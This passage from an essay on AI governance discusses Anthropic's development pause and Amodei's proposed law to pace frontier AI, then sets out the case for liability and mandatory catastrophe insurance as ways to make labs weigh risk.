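Outsiders can't easily check how much the delay set Anthropic back. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Karpf objects that Anthropic was already winning the race when Amodei first called for a slowdown in September. A leader can wait without falling behind, and it gains the most from a rule that holds its rivals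 in place. But Altman and Musk, neither of whom was ahead, also responded favourably to the proposal.

Amodei doesn't expect Anthropic's example to be enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects a full stop, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposes a law that would limit the speed of development and require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators working within each company. He presents Anthropic's steps as evidence that it believes in those principles. Unlike Uber, which broke rules it wanted legislators to abolish, Anthropic is following rules it wants them to write. Both strategies depend on legislators changing the law to match what the company does, but only Anthropic is worse off if they don't.

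### The case that liability can still work

Defenders of liability can accept most of this and still argue that liability suits AI. Nearly all the harm AI has done so far has been ordinary, with a victim who can sue and a company that can pay. Trout agrees that for such accidents competition and liability already push in the same direction. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion over pirated books and stayed in business. Frontier companies are also becoming easier to deter as they grow rich and sell shares to the public, because a listed company has to warn investors about serious legal risks.

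For catastrophes, their best argument is that nobody has yet tried the right kind of liability. Weil would charge companies for the risk they create, before any disaster happens, and one of Gan's cases works much like this. The three labs still compete for the prize, but each takes full account of the danger its own research adds for all of them. They cut the share of their computing power that goes to capability from 50 to 3.1 per cent, and by the model's formula the takeoff period lasts about 37 months. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 33 per cent, which is about 60 per cent of the reduction a common rule achieves. If the starting risk is 25 per cent, the reduction is about 80 per cent of what a common rule achieves. Real damages would also cover people outside the industry, whom the model leaves out, so an accurate charge would slow the labs further.

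Accuracy is the weak point, because courts would have to put a price on a danger that hasn't yet caused a disaster, and do it within months. An insurer could do part of this sooner, because a company pays its premium in advance and so bears the cost before release instead of years later. Trout proposes that governments require frontier developers to insure specifically against catastrophes. The rule would encourage a single specialised insurer, ideally owned jointly by the developers, and would bar each developer from insuring itself. Such an insurer would have no product of its own to rush out, and it could pay for safety research that no single lab wants to fund for its rivals' benefit.

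Trout accepts that losses on the scale of human extinction would remain uninsurable, but hopes that the precautions against a $20 billion disaster would also make a much larger one less likely. Like Weil's juries, the insurer would have difficulty estimating a very small chance of an enormous loss. But unlike a jury, which decides a case only once, it could correct its estimate when it renewed the policy.
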